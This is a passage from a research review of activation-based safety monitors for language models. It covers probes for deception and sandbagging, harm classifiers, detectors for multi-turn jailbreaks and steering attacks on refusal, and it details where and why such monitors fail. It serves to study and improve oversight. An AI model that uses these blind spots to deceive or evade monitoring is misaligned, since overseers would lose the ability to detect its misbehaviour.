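The second row of the table is a fairer test, because the selection used no data from the test datasets. Yoo and Skapars showed GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the eight role-playing examples with the highest values on each PC and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars did this twice and kept the 19 PCs that received a 6, the highest rating given, both times.

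A probe on these 19 PCs closed 78% of the gap between the full-activation probe and the search on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. It also beat a probe on the 19 highest-variance PCs and one on the 81 PCs left over. Yoo and Skapars did not compare it with a probe on 19 randomly chosen PCs, which would be a useful control because the search's choices were spread so evenly.

GPT-5-mini's ratings give some idea of what the probe on full activations was getting wrong. It gave a 6 to PC 62, which contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. It gave only a 3 to PC 9, which contrasts language about medical leave with language about project status, although the search chose PC 9 for two datasets. A person or model can filter out incidental features like PC 9 only if they know what the monitor is meant to detect. This is feasible for a new form of deception, but less so for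 a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Truncation on familiar data

In other experiments, keeping only a few top principal components barely reduced detection performance. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied what small models do when they can't answer a factual question. They may refuse or confabulate, which means confidently giving a wrong answer. Kazei trained probes to predict the outcome from the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

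Kazei compressed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B from 2,048 dimensions to between 4 and 64 principal components (PCs). For each of five labels, including whether the answer would be correct, accuracy at the best layer changed by at most five percentage points across this range. Two PCs were enough to tell refusals from confabulations with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always guessing confabulation. With 16 PCs, a probe on the final layer reached 89.4%.

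In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested compression on a task unrelated to safety. They trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones in Twitter and Reddit posts. Using 64 principal components instead of the full activations changed the AUROC by less than one percentage point across models and layers, including Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions.

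Yao and colleagues made this comparison only for the difference of class means, the method truncation is least likely to harm. In Kazei's data, for example, the difference of means between refusals and confabulations had 96% of its length in the plane of the top two PCs, while the trained probe's direction had only 47%. The trained probe gives more weight to low-variance directions, where the classes overlap less, so truncation could harm it more. Yao and colleagues used 64 PCs for their trained probes too, reasoning that each later PC holds less than 1% of the variance. That doesn't rule out a loss, since a low-variance PC can separate two classes that the top PC can't.

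These results differ from Yoo and Skapars' in large part because they come from tests on data like the training data. Kazei used the same set of questions for training and testing, and Yao and colleagues compared truncated and full activations within each dataset. Yoo and Skapars' probes also did well with 100 principal components when training and test data matched.

The classes were also fairly balanced. Kazei compared refusals with confabulations, and 27% of these responses were refusals, so the shift in activations between the two classes added substantially to the variance. If refusals were one in 10,000, the same shift would add about 2,000 times less variance and could easily drop out of the top two PCs. Neither sweep tested PCs computed from data in which the target was rare.

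Kazei's task may also have been easy for reasons unrelated to the model's internal state. All the refusals came from questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. Classifiers given only features of the question came within 7.4 points of the probe at telling refusals from confabulations.

Truncation can preserve the information needed to predict a label while discarding most of the direction that controls the behaviour. Kazei found a direction that, when added to the activations, made the model begin with a refusal on all 30 questions tested. The top 16 PCs captured at most 14% of this direction's squared length. Adding the missing direction to the probe did not improve its AUROC of 0.944, so the truncation had lost little information about the label.

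### When the top components are noise

Removing high-variance directions can sometimes improve a monitor. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that unfold over many turns. The detector measures how far the activation moves along a chosen direction at each turn and adds up these movements. The researchers first removed that direction's components along the main directions of variation in benign conversations. Removing only the benign mean gave an AUROC of 0.750. Removing one high-variance direction as well raised it to 0.912, and the gains levelled off after about 8 to 16 removals.

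The leading directions separated tool responses from user turns, and later ones separated one tool from another. Ordinary PCA would have kept these directions. However, removing them might make an attack harder to detect if it appeared mainly as an unusual pattern of tool use.

In GPT-2, two directions hold most of the variance. When Salfati kept 64 PCs, which hold about 99% of the variance, the model's perplexity was still 524, or 11 times its normal value. Yao and colleagues lost less than a point of AUROC with the same number of PCs. Although the models differ, the contrast illustrates how much less information predicting one label takes than predicting the next token.

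Salfati also added small amounts of noise along each PC and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Noise of a given size had about the same effect along all 768 directions, whether their variance was high or low. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to noise along it, and concludes that importance is spread widely. But if sensitivity is uniform and variance is concentrated, their product must be concentrated too. The perplexities are better evidence than this formula. One possible explanation is that a few tokens with very large activations produce most of the variance, while the differences between ordinary tokens lie along other directions.

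### Narrowing the model itself

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, compressed the activations that the model itself uses, rather than a copy for a monitor. They inserted two matrices near the start of the network, one halving the number of dimensions in each activation and the other restoring the original number, so later layers received only information that passed through the smaller space. They then trained the modified models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

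They aimed to defend against steering attacks, in which someone with access to the model pushes its activations away from refusal. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Width of the narrow part | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | Retrained without narrowing, attacked | Retrained with narrowing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
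| Gemma 1.1 7B | 1,536 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1,792 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Llama 2 and Gemma can therefore refuse most harmful requests after losing half the dimensions at one point in the network. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because it could mean that the narrower model represents harmfulness poorly or that the attack still works. The attack also pushed the models towards refusing harmless requests. The narrowed Llama 2 refused 30% of them, Gemma 41% and Qwen 74%. Teo and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the scores do not directly measure whether a model recognised harm.

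They also tried a random projection inside one attention head, reducing its vectors to 64 or 96 numbers. This protected refusal in all three models, with scores of 0.89 to 0.94 under attack. But the resulting Llama 2 model failed many tasks unlike its fine-tuning data, including school mathematics and writing database queries, so testing only refusals can miss damage to other abilities.

Half the original width is still more than a thousand dimensions, so these experiments provide little evidence about monitors that keep only ten. But narrowing may change how a model represents safety. When plotted on the top two PCs, harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups in the original Llama 2 but not in the narrowed model. Teo and colleagues suggest that the narrowed model may represent safety nonlinearly. If so, a linear monitor could fail even when the model still refuses harmful prompts.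 The plots don't establish this, though, because the groups might still separate along a later PC.

### Seven numbers for a prompt

Some monitors reduce activations to a few hand-designed summary numbers. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) built one called HERALD in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. It uses linear discriminant analysis to fit a harm direction at every layer, then projects the last token's activation at each layer onto that layer's direction. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions per layer, this reduces 131,072 numbers to 32.

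HERALD then summarises these 32 projections in seven numbers:

- the projection at the last layer
- the average over all layers
- the rise from the first layer to the last
- how sharply the sequence bends
- the share of steps between layers at which it rises
- the first layer at which it passes a threshold
- the projection at that layer.

A small neural network turns the seven numbers into a score.

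Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on one dataset of prompts and tested it on eight benchmarks. They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, and average it over the harmful and harmless classes. Using OLMo2-7B's activations, HERALD had an average F1 of 89.3 out of 100. The best of four separate guard models, which read the text instead, scored 87.8.

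Most of this performance came from one number, the projection at the last layer. It gave an F1 of 87.8 on its own, and the other six features added 1.5 points. They helped slightly more on a benchmark of jailbreaks, raising F1 from 96.3 to 98.4. Mohammad and Bayazıt think this is because harmful intent in a jailbreak emerges gradually over the layers, while a harmless prompt may score high at the last layer by coincidence.

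The choice of direction mattered far more than the number of features. With one dimension kept per layer, random directions gave an F1 of 79.9, while the difference of class means gave 88.5, close to the full 89.3. Linear discriminant analysis needs an estimate of the covariance. When Mohammad and Bayazıt used the raw estimate without stabilising it, F1 fell to 63.7, so a badly estimated direction can be worse than a random one.

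Guessing would score about 50 or less, so the random-direction score is high for a method that ignores the labels when choosing directions. Either many of the differences between harmful and harmless prompts lie along high-variance directions, or superficial differences make these benchmarks easy. A low loss on such a test is weak evidence that seven numbers retain information about subtler harms.

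HERALD did less well on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, scoring 8.4 and 4.3 points below the best guard model. Mohammad and Bayazıt say that these benchmarks contain more implicit and context-dependent harms, which align poorly with a direction fitted to explicit ones. They suggest using several directions per layer. But a classifier that used the whole embedding vector scored even lower than HERALD on both benchmarks, so unsuitable training data could be as much a cause as compression. A probe on the full activation of a late layer would help separate the two explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

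### Five numbers for a conversation

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, tested whether a detector could recognise a multi-turn attack from how much the activations moved, regardless of direction. In these attacks, a user builds trust, steers the conversation towards a forbidden subject and only then makes the harmful request. Kulkarni recorded an activation v at each user turn and calculated the distance moved since the previous turn,

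m_t = ‖v_t − v_(t−1)‖

The detector uses five numbers: the latest distance, the total distance so far, the average distance, the change from the previous distance, and the cosine between the latest two activations. A set of decision trees combines them into a score, and the detector flags a conversation if any turn scores above 0.5.

For Google's Gemma 3 27B, a detector using only these five numbers caught 89.6% of attacks in conversations that another language model had written. A detector using only the activation, which has 5,376 numbers, caught 76.2%. Using both caught 93.8%, with 3.5% false alarms. The five numbers may have done better than the activation because they contain information about earlier turns that a single activation may not preserve.

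The result changed when Kulkarni added real conversations and a benchmark of other attacks to the training and test data. Across four models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, a detector using only the five numbers caught 87% to 93% of attacks but also flagged 57% to 74% of benign conversations. A detector that also used the full activations caught 85% to 89% of attacks and flagged 2% to 4% of benign conversations.

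Kulkarni did not adjust the thresholds to give equal false-alarm rates, but the results can be roughly converted to a common rate by assuming that scores for attacks and benign conversations follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance. Under that assumption, if a monitor catches 90% of attacks with a 65% false-alarm rate, the two mean scores are 0.9 standard deviations apart. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, that monitor would catch only about 14% of attacks, while the best detector with full activations caught 89.4%.

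Some of this gap may come from the classifier rather than the compression. A threshold on the total distance, with no training, caught 99% to 100% of attacks with false-alarm rates of 29% to 62%. Total distance is one of the five numbers, so the best possible monitor using all five should do at least as well. Even a 29% false-alarm rate, however, would be far too high for routine use.

Detection also varied widely between sources, which the pooled results don't show. The full detector caught at least 99% of attacks from the benchmark but only 52% to 58% of those in real conversations. When Kulkarni trained it only on artificial conversations, it flagged 99.1% of benign real conversations as attacks. Real users may change subject often, which moves the activations a long way even when there is no attack.

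*PsychoPass* (2026) gives another reason for caution about tests like these. It also describes the shape of a conversation's path, but uses embeddings of the text instead of a model's activations. A naive first test gave a nearly perfect AUROC, and the researchers then ran further experiments to separate the path's shape from confounders.

### Losses under different compressions

The losses in the table are not directly comparable, because the studies use different measures and only some compare the compressed activations with the full ones.

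| Study | Dimensions kept | How chosen | Test | Loss or gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Skapars | 100 of 4,096 | Top PCs of role-playing data | Three other kinds of deception, with probes trained on each | AUROC loss of at most 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Yoo and Skapars | About 15 of 4,096 | Search using test-set labels | The two harder datasets, with probes trained on role-playing | AUROC gains of 0.22 and 0.23 |
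| Yoo and Skapars | 19 of 4,096 | Language-model judge | Same as above | AUROC gains of 0.18 and 0.06 |
| Kazei | 4 to 64 of 2,048 | Top PCs | Refusal, correctness and related labels, on familiar data | Accuracy varies by at most 5 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 64 of up to 8,192 | Top PCs | Rhetorical questions, on familiar data | AUROC changes by less than 0.01 |
| *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* | All but the benign mean and one high-variance direction | Variance in benign conversations | Multi-turn attacks on agents | AUROC gain of 0.16 over removing the mean alone |
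| Salfati | 64 of 768 | Top PCs | GPT-2's next-token prediction | Perplexity rises from 47 to 524 |
| Teo and colleagues | Half | Learned in fine-tuning | Refusal of harmful requests under a steering attack | Refusal rates of 0.95, 0.82 and 0.23, against 0.92 to 0.99 for the original models without an attack |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | 1 number instead of 7 | Harm direction at the last layer | Eight benchmarks of harmful prompts | F1 loss of 1.5 points; loss from full activations not measured |
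| Kulkarni | 5 numbers per turn | Designed by hand | Multi-turn attacks from three sources | False alarms rise from 2–4% to 57–74% at similar detection |

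## Tests of monitors on kinds of harm absent from training

The role-playing probes in Yoo and Skapars' experiment failed on unfamiliar deception because of their training data, not because they had too few dimensions. Other researchers have run similar tests on full activations, training a monitor on some kinds of harm and testing it on others. To separate the possible causes of a low score in such a test, researchers need a reference probe trained on labelled examples of the new kind of harm, and ideally a second one trained on compressed activations.

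| Cause of the failure | Trained on the new kind, full activations | Trained on the new kind, compressed activations | Trained on familiar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is absent | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The compression discarded it | Works | Fails | Fails |
| The probe learned the wrong direction | Works | Works | Fails |

For example, the failure on sycophantic lying in Ying and colleagues' chat model belongs in the last row. The table is only a guide, because a reference probe can fail from too little training data or succeed by learning an incidental feature of the new dataset. A badly placed threshold can also cause misses even when the direction is right. Most studies of unfamiliar harms don't compress activations before fitting the probe, so they can help distinguish the first cause from the third but provide little evidence about the second.

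### One probe and ten deception datasets

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on simple factual claims, presenting each one as the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The reply was identical both times, so the probes had to rely on how the instruction changed the activations. They left out the last five tokens of each reply to keep the probes from learning to detect whether the claim was true.

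The ten test datasets contained replies that the model had written itself, in scenarios such as deliberately underperforming or lying under pressure. The baseline probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across them. Reference probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Nearly every dataset therefore has a direction that separates honest from deceptive replies, but the baseline probe learned a different one. The reference probes' high scores may be partly due to incidental features, because each probe's training and test examples came from the same source.

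The baseline's scores varied widely around the average. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model is told in its prompt to lie, but 0.374 on a part of MASK, a benchmark in which models are pressured to contradict facts they know. A score below 0.5 means that the baseline usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson assigned to protect the company's reputation, and the baseline flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

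Across 2,000 probes, the choice of training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5% and the choice of layer 2.7%. To find better instructions, the researchers wrote 57 new pairs, including pairs for 16 types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. The single probe that did best on a small validation sample raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each test dataset raised it to 0.797.

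The figure of 0.797 is an upper bound because choosing the best probe requires labels from the test data. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the choice was not just luck. They also generated new test data for each of the 16 types of deception and found that knowing the type in advance helps, but not reliably. The probe for the matching type beat the baseline on 12 of the types but ranked in the top three on only 8.

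Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should match probes to specific threats instead of looking for a universal detector. Even the best type-specific probes, however, closed well under half of the gap between the baseline and the reference probes. Their results are strong evidence against relying on one probe trained on simple instructions, but weaker evidence that no single direction would work, because the validation sample came from only three of the ten datasets and the candidates all came from instruction pairs. Ying and colleagues' joint probe did work across domains, though it had labelled examples from each.

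### Deception without an instruction

Training data for deception probes often comes from telling a model to lie, but a model in use may deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each scenario gave the model a fact, and a user then asked about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous version, the scenario gave the model only an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had deceived the user.

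| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies. If scores follow Gaussian distributions with equal variance, the drop in AUROC from 0.981 to 0.918 reduces the share of spontaneous deception caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from about 73% to about 36%. The last row may be optimistic because it reports the combination of token positions that transferred best.

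The directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Cosine is symmetric, so it can't explain why transfer worked better one way than the other, but the distance between the classes might. At a cosine of 0.5, a probe has an AUROC of 0.96 if deception shifts activations by 5 standard deviations, and above 0.999 if it shifts them by 10. Instructed deception may be so easy to detect that an imprecise direction is good enough. Luikham suggests something similar, and adds that noisier labels may have kept the spontaneous probes from fitting features specific to their setting.

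Probes that also had to name the type of deception transferred much worse. Those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, though they classified 99.5% of honest replies correctly. Probes trained on spontaneous examples recognised 93% of fabrications and 77% of omissions. The information was therefore available, but the probes trained on instructed examples had learned the wrong directions or the wrong boundaries between classes.

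In the same experiment, even a probe both trained and tested on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The activations at that point apparently contain little linear information about whether the model will deceive. A monitor that reads only the prompt would miss most spontaneous deception, however many dimensions it kept.

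### Probes that learn the wording

Harm probes can fail more severely. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last token's activation in seven models. The harmless training examples were instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources, but they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

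In the worst case, the classifier trained on Gemma 3 27B and ForbiddenQuestions caught no HarmBench requests but flagged 10.2% of the instructions in Dolly, a harmless dataset. A lower threshold would not have fixed this, because a tenth of the harmless instructions scored higher than every HarmBench request. The classifier may have treated harmful instructions as harmless because its harmful training examples were questions and its harmless ones were instructions.

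Wang and colleagues tested directly for this kind of shortcut. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious requests with innocent ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still classified 63% to 92% of the cleaned requests as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Alarming words also led the classifiers to flag 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of innocent requests with words such as "kill".

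A classifier that only counted short sequences of words scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar datasets. This shows that wording is enough to do well on the benchmarks, but not that the probes rely on it. The cleaned requests are better evidence that they do, because the probes still flagged them after the harmful content was removed.

When asked directly whether a request was safe, three of the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the requests in every dataset tested. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. The best explanation of the failures is that the probes learned the wrong direction, but this test doesn't establish that the activations they read contained the right information, because a question gives the model more tokens in which to work out the answer. Probes trained on HarmBench reached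 about 99%, but they could have used the same shortcuts. A probe trained to separate harmful requests from their cleaned versions would be a better reference.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations on the top two principal components, and the harmful requests fell in the same clusters as their cleaned versions. A monitor that kept only those two components would probably fail to distinguish a request about a bomb from one about bread, because sentence structure accounts for more of the variance than that difference does.

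### Leaving out whole datasets

Researchers usually test a probe on a random fifth or tenth of the same data they used to train it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates results. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. He trained a probe on 17 of the datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

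For Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 with the ordinary method and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The gap was 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B and 15.4 and 16.5 points for two smaller Qwen models. On the left-out datasets in Llama, a small neural network had an AUROC of only 0.841, so using a more complex function of the activation did not help.

Results for individual datasets varied even more. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training, though both contain direct harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. An AUROC for one model and one collection of unfamiliar attacks is therefore a poor guide to performance on other models or attacks.

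Part of the drop in AUROC may be due to scores shifting between probes. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so AUROC can't be computed for each of them separately, and Fomin had to pool scores from 17 different probes. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, pooling can mix up the ranking even when each probe ranks well. But accuracy on mixed datasets also fell, as we would expect if the probe had learned the wrong direction. On one dataset that was half malicious, accuracy was 94.5% with training examples from the same source and 69.1% without. On a much smaller dataset, accuracy was 80.2% with them and 77.7% without, so unfamiliarity accounts for little of the error there.

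A dataset left out of training may still contain kinds of harm that the training data covers. When Fomin held out HarmBench, the training data still included AdvBench, which has many of the same crimes. Probes may therefore do worse than these results suggest on a harm unlike any in the training data.

A classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy, so Fomin also removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and retrained the safety probes. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a set of attacks in emails but fell by 34.4 points on the injections in tool output. The directions that identify a dataset overlap with those that reveal attacks. This is one of the few cases here in which deliberately discarding dimensions clearly hurt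 detection of an unfamiliar attack.

### Latent Guard on reworded requests

A monitor also has to compete with the model's own refusal, which costs nothing extra. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, made this comparison for 38 activation-based monitors on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They started from Latent Guard, the classifier that the researchers behind *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* built from their harmfulness clusters. It compares an activation with the average harmful and average harmless activation at each layer:

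score(x) = average over layers of [ cos(h_ℓ, μ_ℓ⁺) − cos(h_ℓ, μ_ℓ⁻) ]

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, and μ_ℓ⁺ and μ_ℓ⁻ are the two averages. The score reduces the activations from every layer to one number, and Latent Guard flags a prompt if that number is zero or higher.

The test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, all reworded from existing requests. Some of the harmful prompts used slang, dialect or misspellings, 750 included a persuasive justification, and 300 were placed inside a jailbreak. Of the harmless prompts, 300 were placed inside similar jailbreaks and the other 236 had a violent or criminal word added, such as a request for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay. The kinds of harm were familiar, so the set tests monitors on unfamiliar wording rather than new kinds of harm.

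The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Monitor | What it reads | Training examples per class | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | – | – | – | 32.1% |
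| Latent Guard | Last instruction token | 100 | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard | Last instruction token | 2,000 | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | Last instruction token | 2,000 | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 2,000 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 2,000 | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | Trained separately | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard | Last template token | 100 | 0.78 | 43.9% |

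On prompts with familiar wording, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, the original Latent Guard distinguished harmful from harmless prompts less well than a classifier that only weighted counts of words and word pairs, and this was true in every model. Latent Guard had far fewer training examples than the classifier, but training it on 20 times more data barely helped. A linear probe trained on the larger set and applied at the same token did much better. Latent Guard and the probe both output one number, so compression to one dimension can't by itself explain Latent Guard's weakness.

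The linear probe still did no better overall than a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model computes from the text. Its one clear advantage was on persuasive prompts, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher on average and higher in all 15 models. The results are consistent with the monitors using the wrong direction. But all the monitors were trained on other prompts, and there is no reference probe trained on the reworded ones, so the results can't rule out that the activations lacked some of the information.

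In Mishra and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard in every model, including in AUROC on persuasive prompts. This seems to conflict with *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which reported that Latent Guard did far better than Llama Guard 3 on persuasion-based jailbreaks in Qwen2. That paper compared accuracy at each monitor's own threshold, and accuracy on jailbreaks alone doesn't penalise a monitor for also flagging harmless prompts.

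Monitors also have difficulty with prompts that share a topic but differ in purpose. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Probes that ranked prompts well on ordinary benchmarks did much worse on these pairs, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.69 according to Mishra and colleagues. In the cases that define the "wall", recalibrating the threshold did not eliminate the errors, so a shift in scores was not their only cause.

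### Judgment against plan

The best figure in the table comes from moving Latent Guard to the last token before the reply. The median improvement over refusal was 7.4 percentage points, less than the difference between the two medians, and the monitor was ahead in 12 models and behind in none. Whether this makes it a useful check on the model depends on what the score measures. Mishra and colleagues describe a monitor's score as a mixture of two signals:

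score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

The judgment depends on how harmful the request is, while the plan depends on how likely this particular model is to refuse it. The two usually agree, so Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. If both models' monitors gave each prompt the same score, based only on its wording, their AUROCs for predicting their own models' refusals would add up to 1. For example, an AUROC of 0.7 for model A's refusals would mean 0.3 for model B's. If each monitor's scores instead track its own model's refusals, the sum is higher, and the amount above 1 measures how much the scores reflect the plan.

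For Latent Guard, this excess was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token on a set of 1,048 prompts. On the reworded prompts, it reached 0.42 at the template token, close to the 0.49 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. Of the 38 monitors, those with an excess of 0.25 or more beat refusal by 4 to 10 points, those with 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points, and none fell in between.

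A monitor that reads the plan can't catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer, because whatever persuades the model to comply also lowers the score. It can still beat a count of refusals by catching near-refusals. At the median values, the model refuses 32% of harmful prompts, and the monitor flags 94% of those and 18% of the rest:

0.32 × 0.94 + 0.68 × 0.18 ≈ 0.42

All the improvement comes from the second term. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it lacked certain standard refusal phrases, but in an audit of 135 such replies, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in different words. Much of the monitor's advantage therefore comes from comparing it with a crude way of counting refusals, but not all of it, because the monitor also flagged some full compliance, such as a fake news story about an imminent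 earthquake.

The linear probe at the template token caught less as its training set grew from 100 to 2,000 examples per class, and its advantage over refusal fell from 8.2 points to −2.5. If the probe were reading a judgment of harm, more examples labelled for harm should have improved it. Instead, the additional labels moved it away from the plan.

A judgment is useful in some cases that don't show up in the overall comparison. Models refused 65% of harmful prompts with surface rewording but only 5% of those with persuasive justifications. Most activation monitors caught more of the persuasive prompts than refusal did, up to 26% at the instruction token. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its representation of harmfulness, so a monitor that reads the judgment could keep working after such fine-tuning.

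Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class were also much better than refusal at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones that contain alarming words. With thresholds set only on those harmless prompts, the probes caught about 50 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than refusal did. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the instruction token flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak wrapping, while the model refused 4% of them. Any monitor could have this problem if its threshold is set on unrepresentative traffic.

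Each threshold depends on about 24 false alarms per model, so the individual detection rates are imprecise. Better labels would raise the refusal rate on harmful prompts, which would make the monitors at the instruction token look worse by comparison. Mishra and colleagues did not test probes that combine several token positions, which might detect a judgment that no single position reveals.

### Familiar harms in unfamiliar languages

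A familiar harm can also appear in a language the monitor was not trained on. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten languages common online, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six that are rare online, such as Amharic and Khmer.

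A harm direction fitted to the ten common languages also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them, so harmfulness was readable from the activations even where the models often failed to refuse. However, most prompts were machine translations of English benchmarks, and the harmful and harmless examples came from different sources. The separation may therefore reflect differences in phrasing that survived translation, rather than harmfulness.

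The main problem for a monitor was that harmful prompts in rare languages scored lower. Suppose harmful and harmless scores are 3 standard deviations apart, and a threshold set to allow 1% false alarms catches 75% of harmful prompts. If all scores in a new language are 1 standard deviation lower, the same threshold catches only 37%, although the AUROC is still 0.98. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labelled examples of each class in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold. Estimating a new direction from the same few examples usually worked less well.

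They also replaced the single direction with a ten-dimensional subspace. They fitted one harm direction in each of the ten common languages and took the top ten singular vectors, which span all ten directions. A logistic regression combined the ten projections into a score. This classifier beat a random direction in all three models whenever it had labelled examples from the target language. But the random direction was one-dimensional and not learned, so the comparison can't show that ten dimensions are better than one.

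Tests on two other benchmarks make that comparison directly. In Llama, the subspace raised balanced accuracy from 0.653 to 0.765 on MultiJail, a multilingual set of unsafe prompts, and from 0.560 to 0.713 on IndoSafety, which covers Indonesian and related languages. The single direction may have discarded useful information, though some of the gain could come from how the two classifiers set their weights and thresholds. In Qwen and Gemma, the single direction with one calibration example per class did best, so improving the threshold helped more than adding dimensions.

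IndoSafety also includes harms that depend on local culture, such as religious sensitivities and regional separatism. Across the benchmark, the classifiers had the most trouble with leaks of private information, misleading claims and users' overreliance on chatbots, and did better on direct requests for malicious help. Aziz and colleagues note that the harder prompts use less explicit language than many requests about weapons or crime. In this test, some failures came from the change in the kind of harm and could not be explained by the change of language alone.

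## Anomaly detection and the dimensions that compression discards

Supervised probes often miss harms that are absent from their training data, because those harms have no influence on the probe's direction. An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm, because it learns what activations look like on ordinary harmless text and flags new activations that look unusual. In principle, it can therefore respond to a harm that nobody has thought of. It may also depend on different dimensions from a probe, because an unusual activation could stand out most along directions where normal data hardly varies, and PCA discards those directions first.

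### Distance in units of normal spread

The standard anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of normal data with each direction scaled by the normal spread along it. If the normal data has mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared distance of an activation x is

Δ²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

PCA on the normal data gives D perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_D, with variances λ₁, …, λ_D. The covariance is the sum of their contributions:

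Σ = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + λ_D u_D u_Dᵀ

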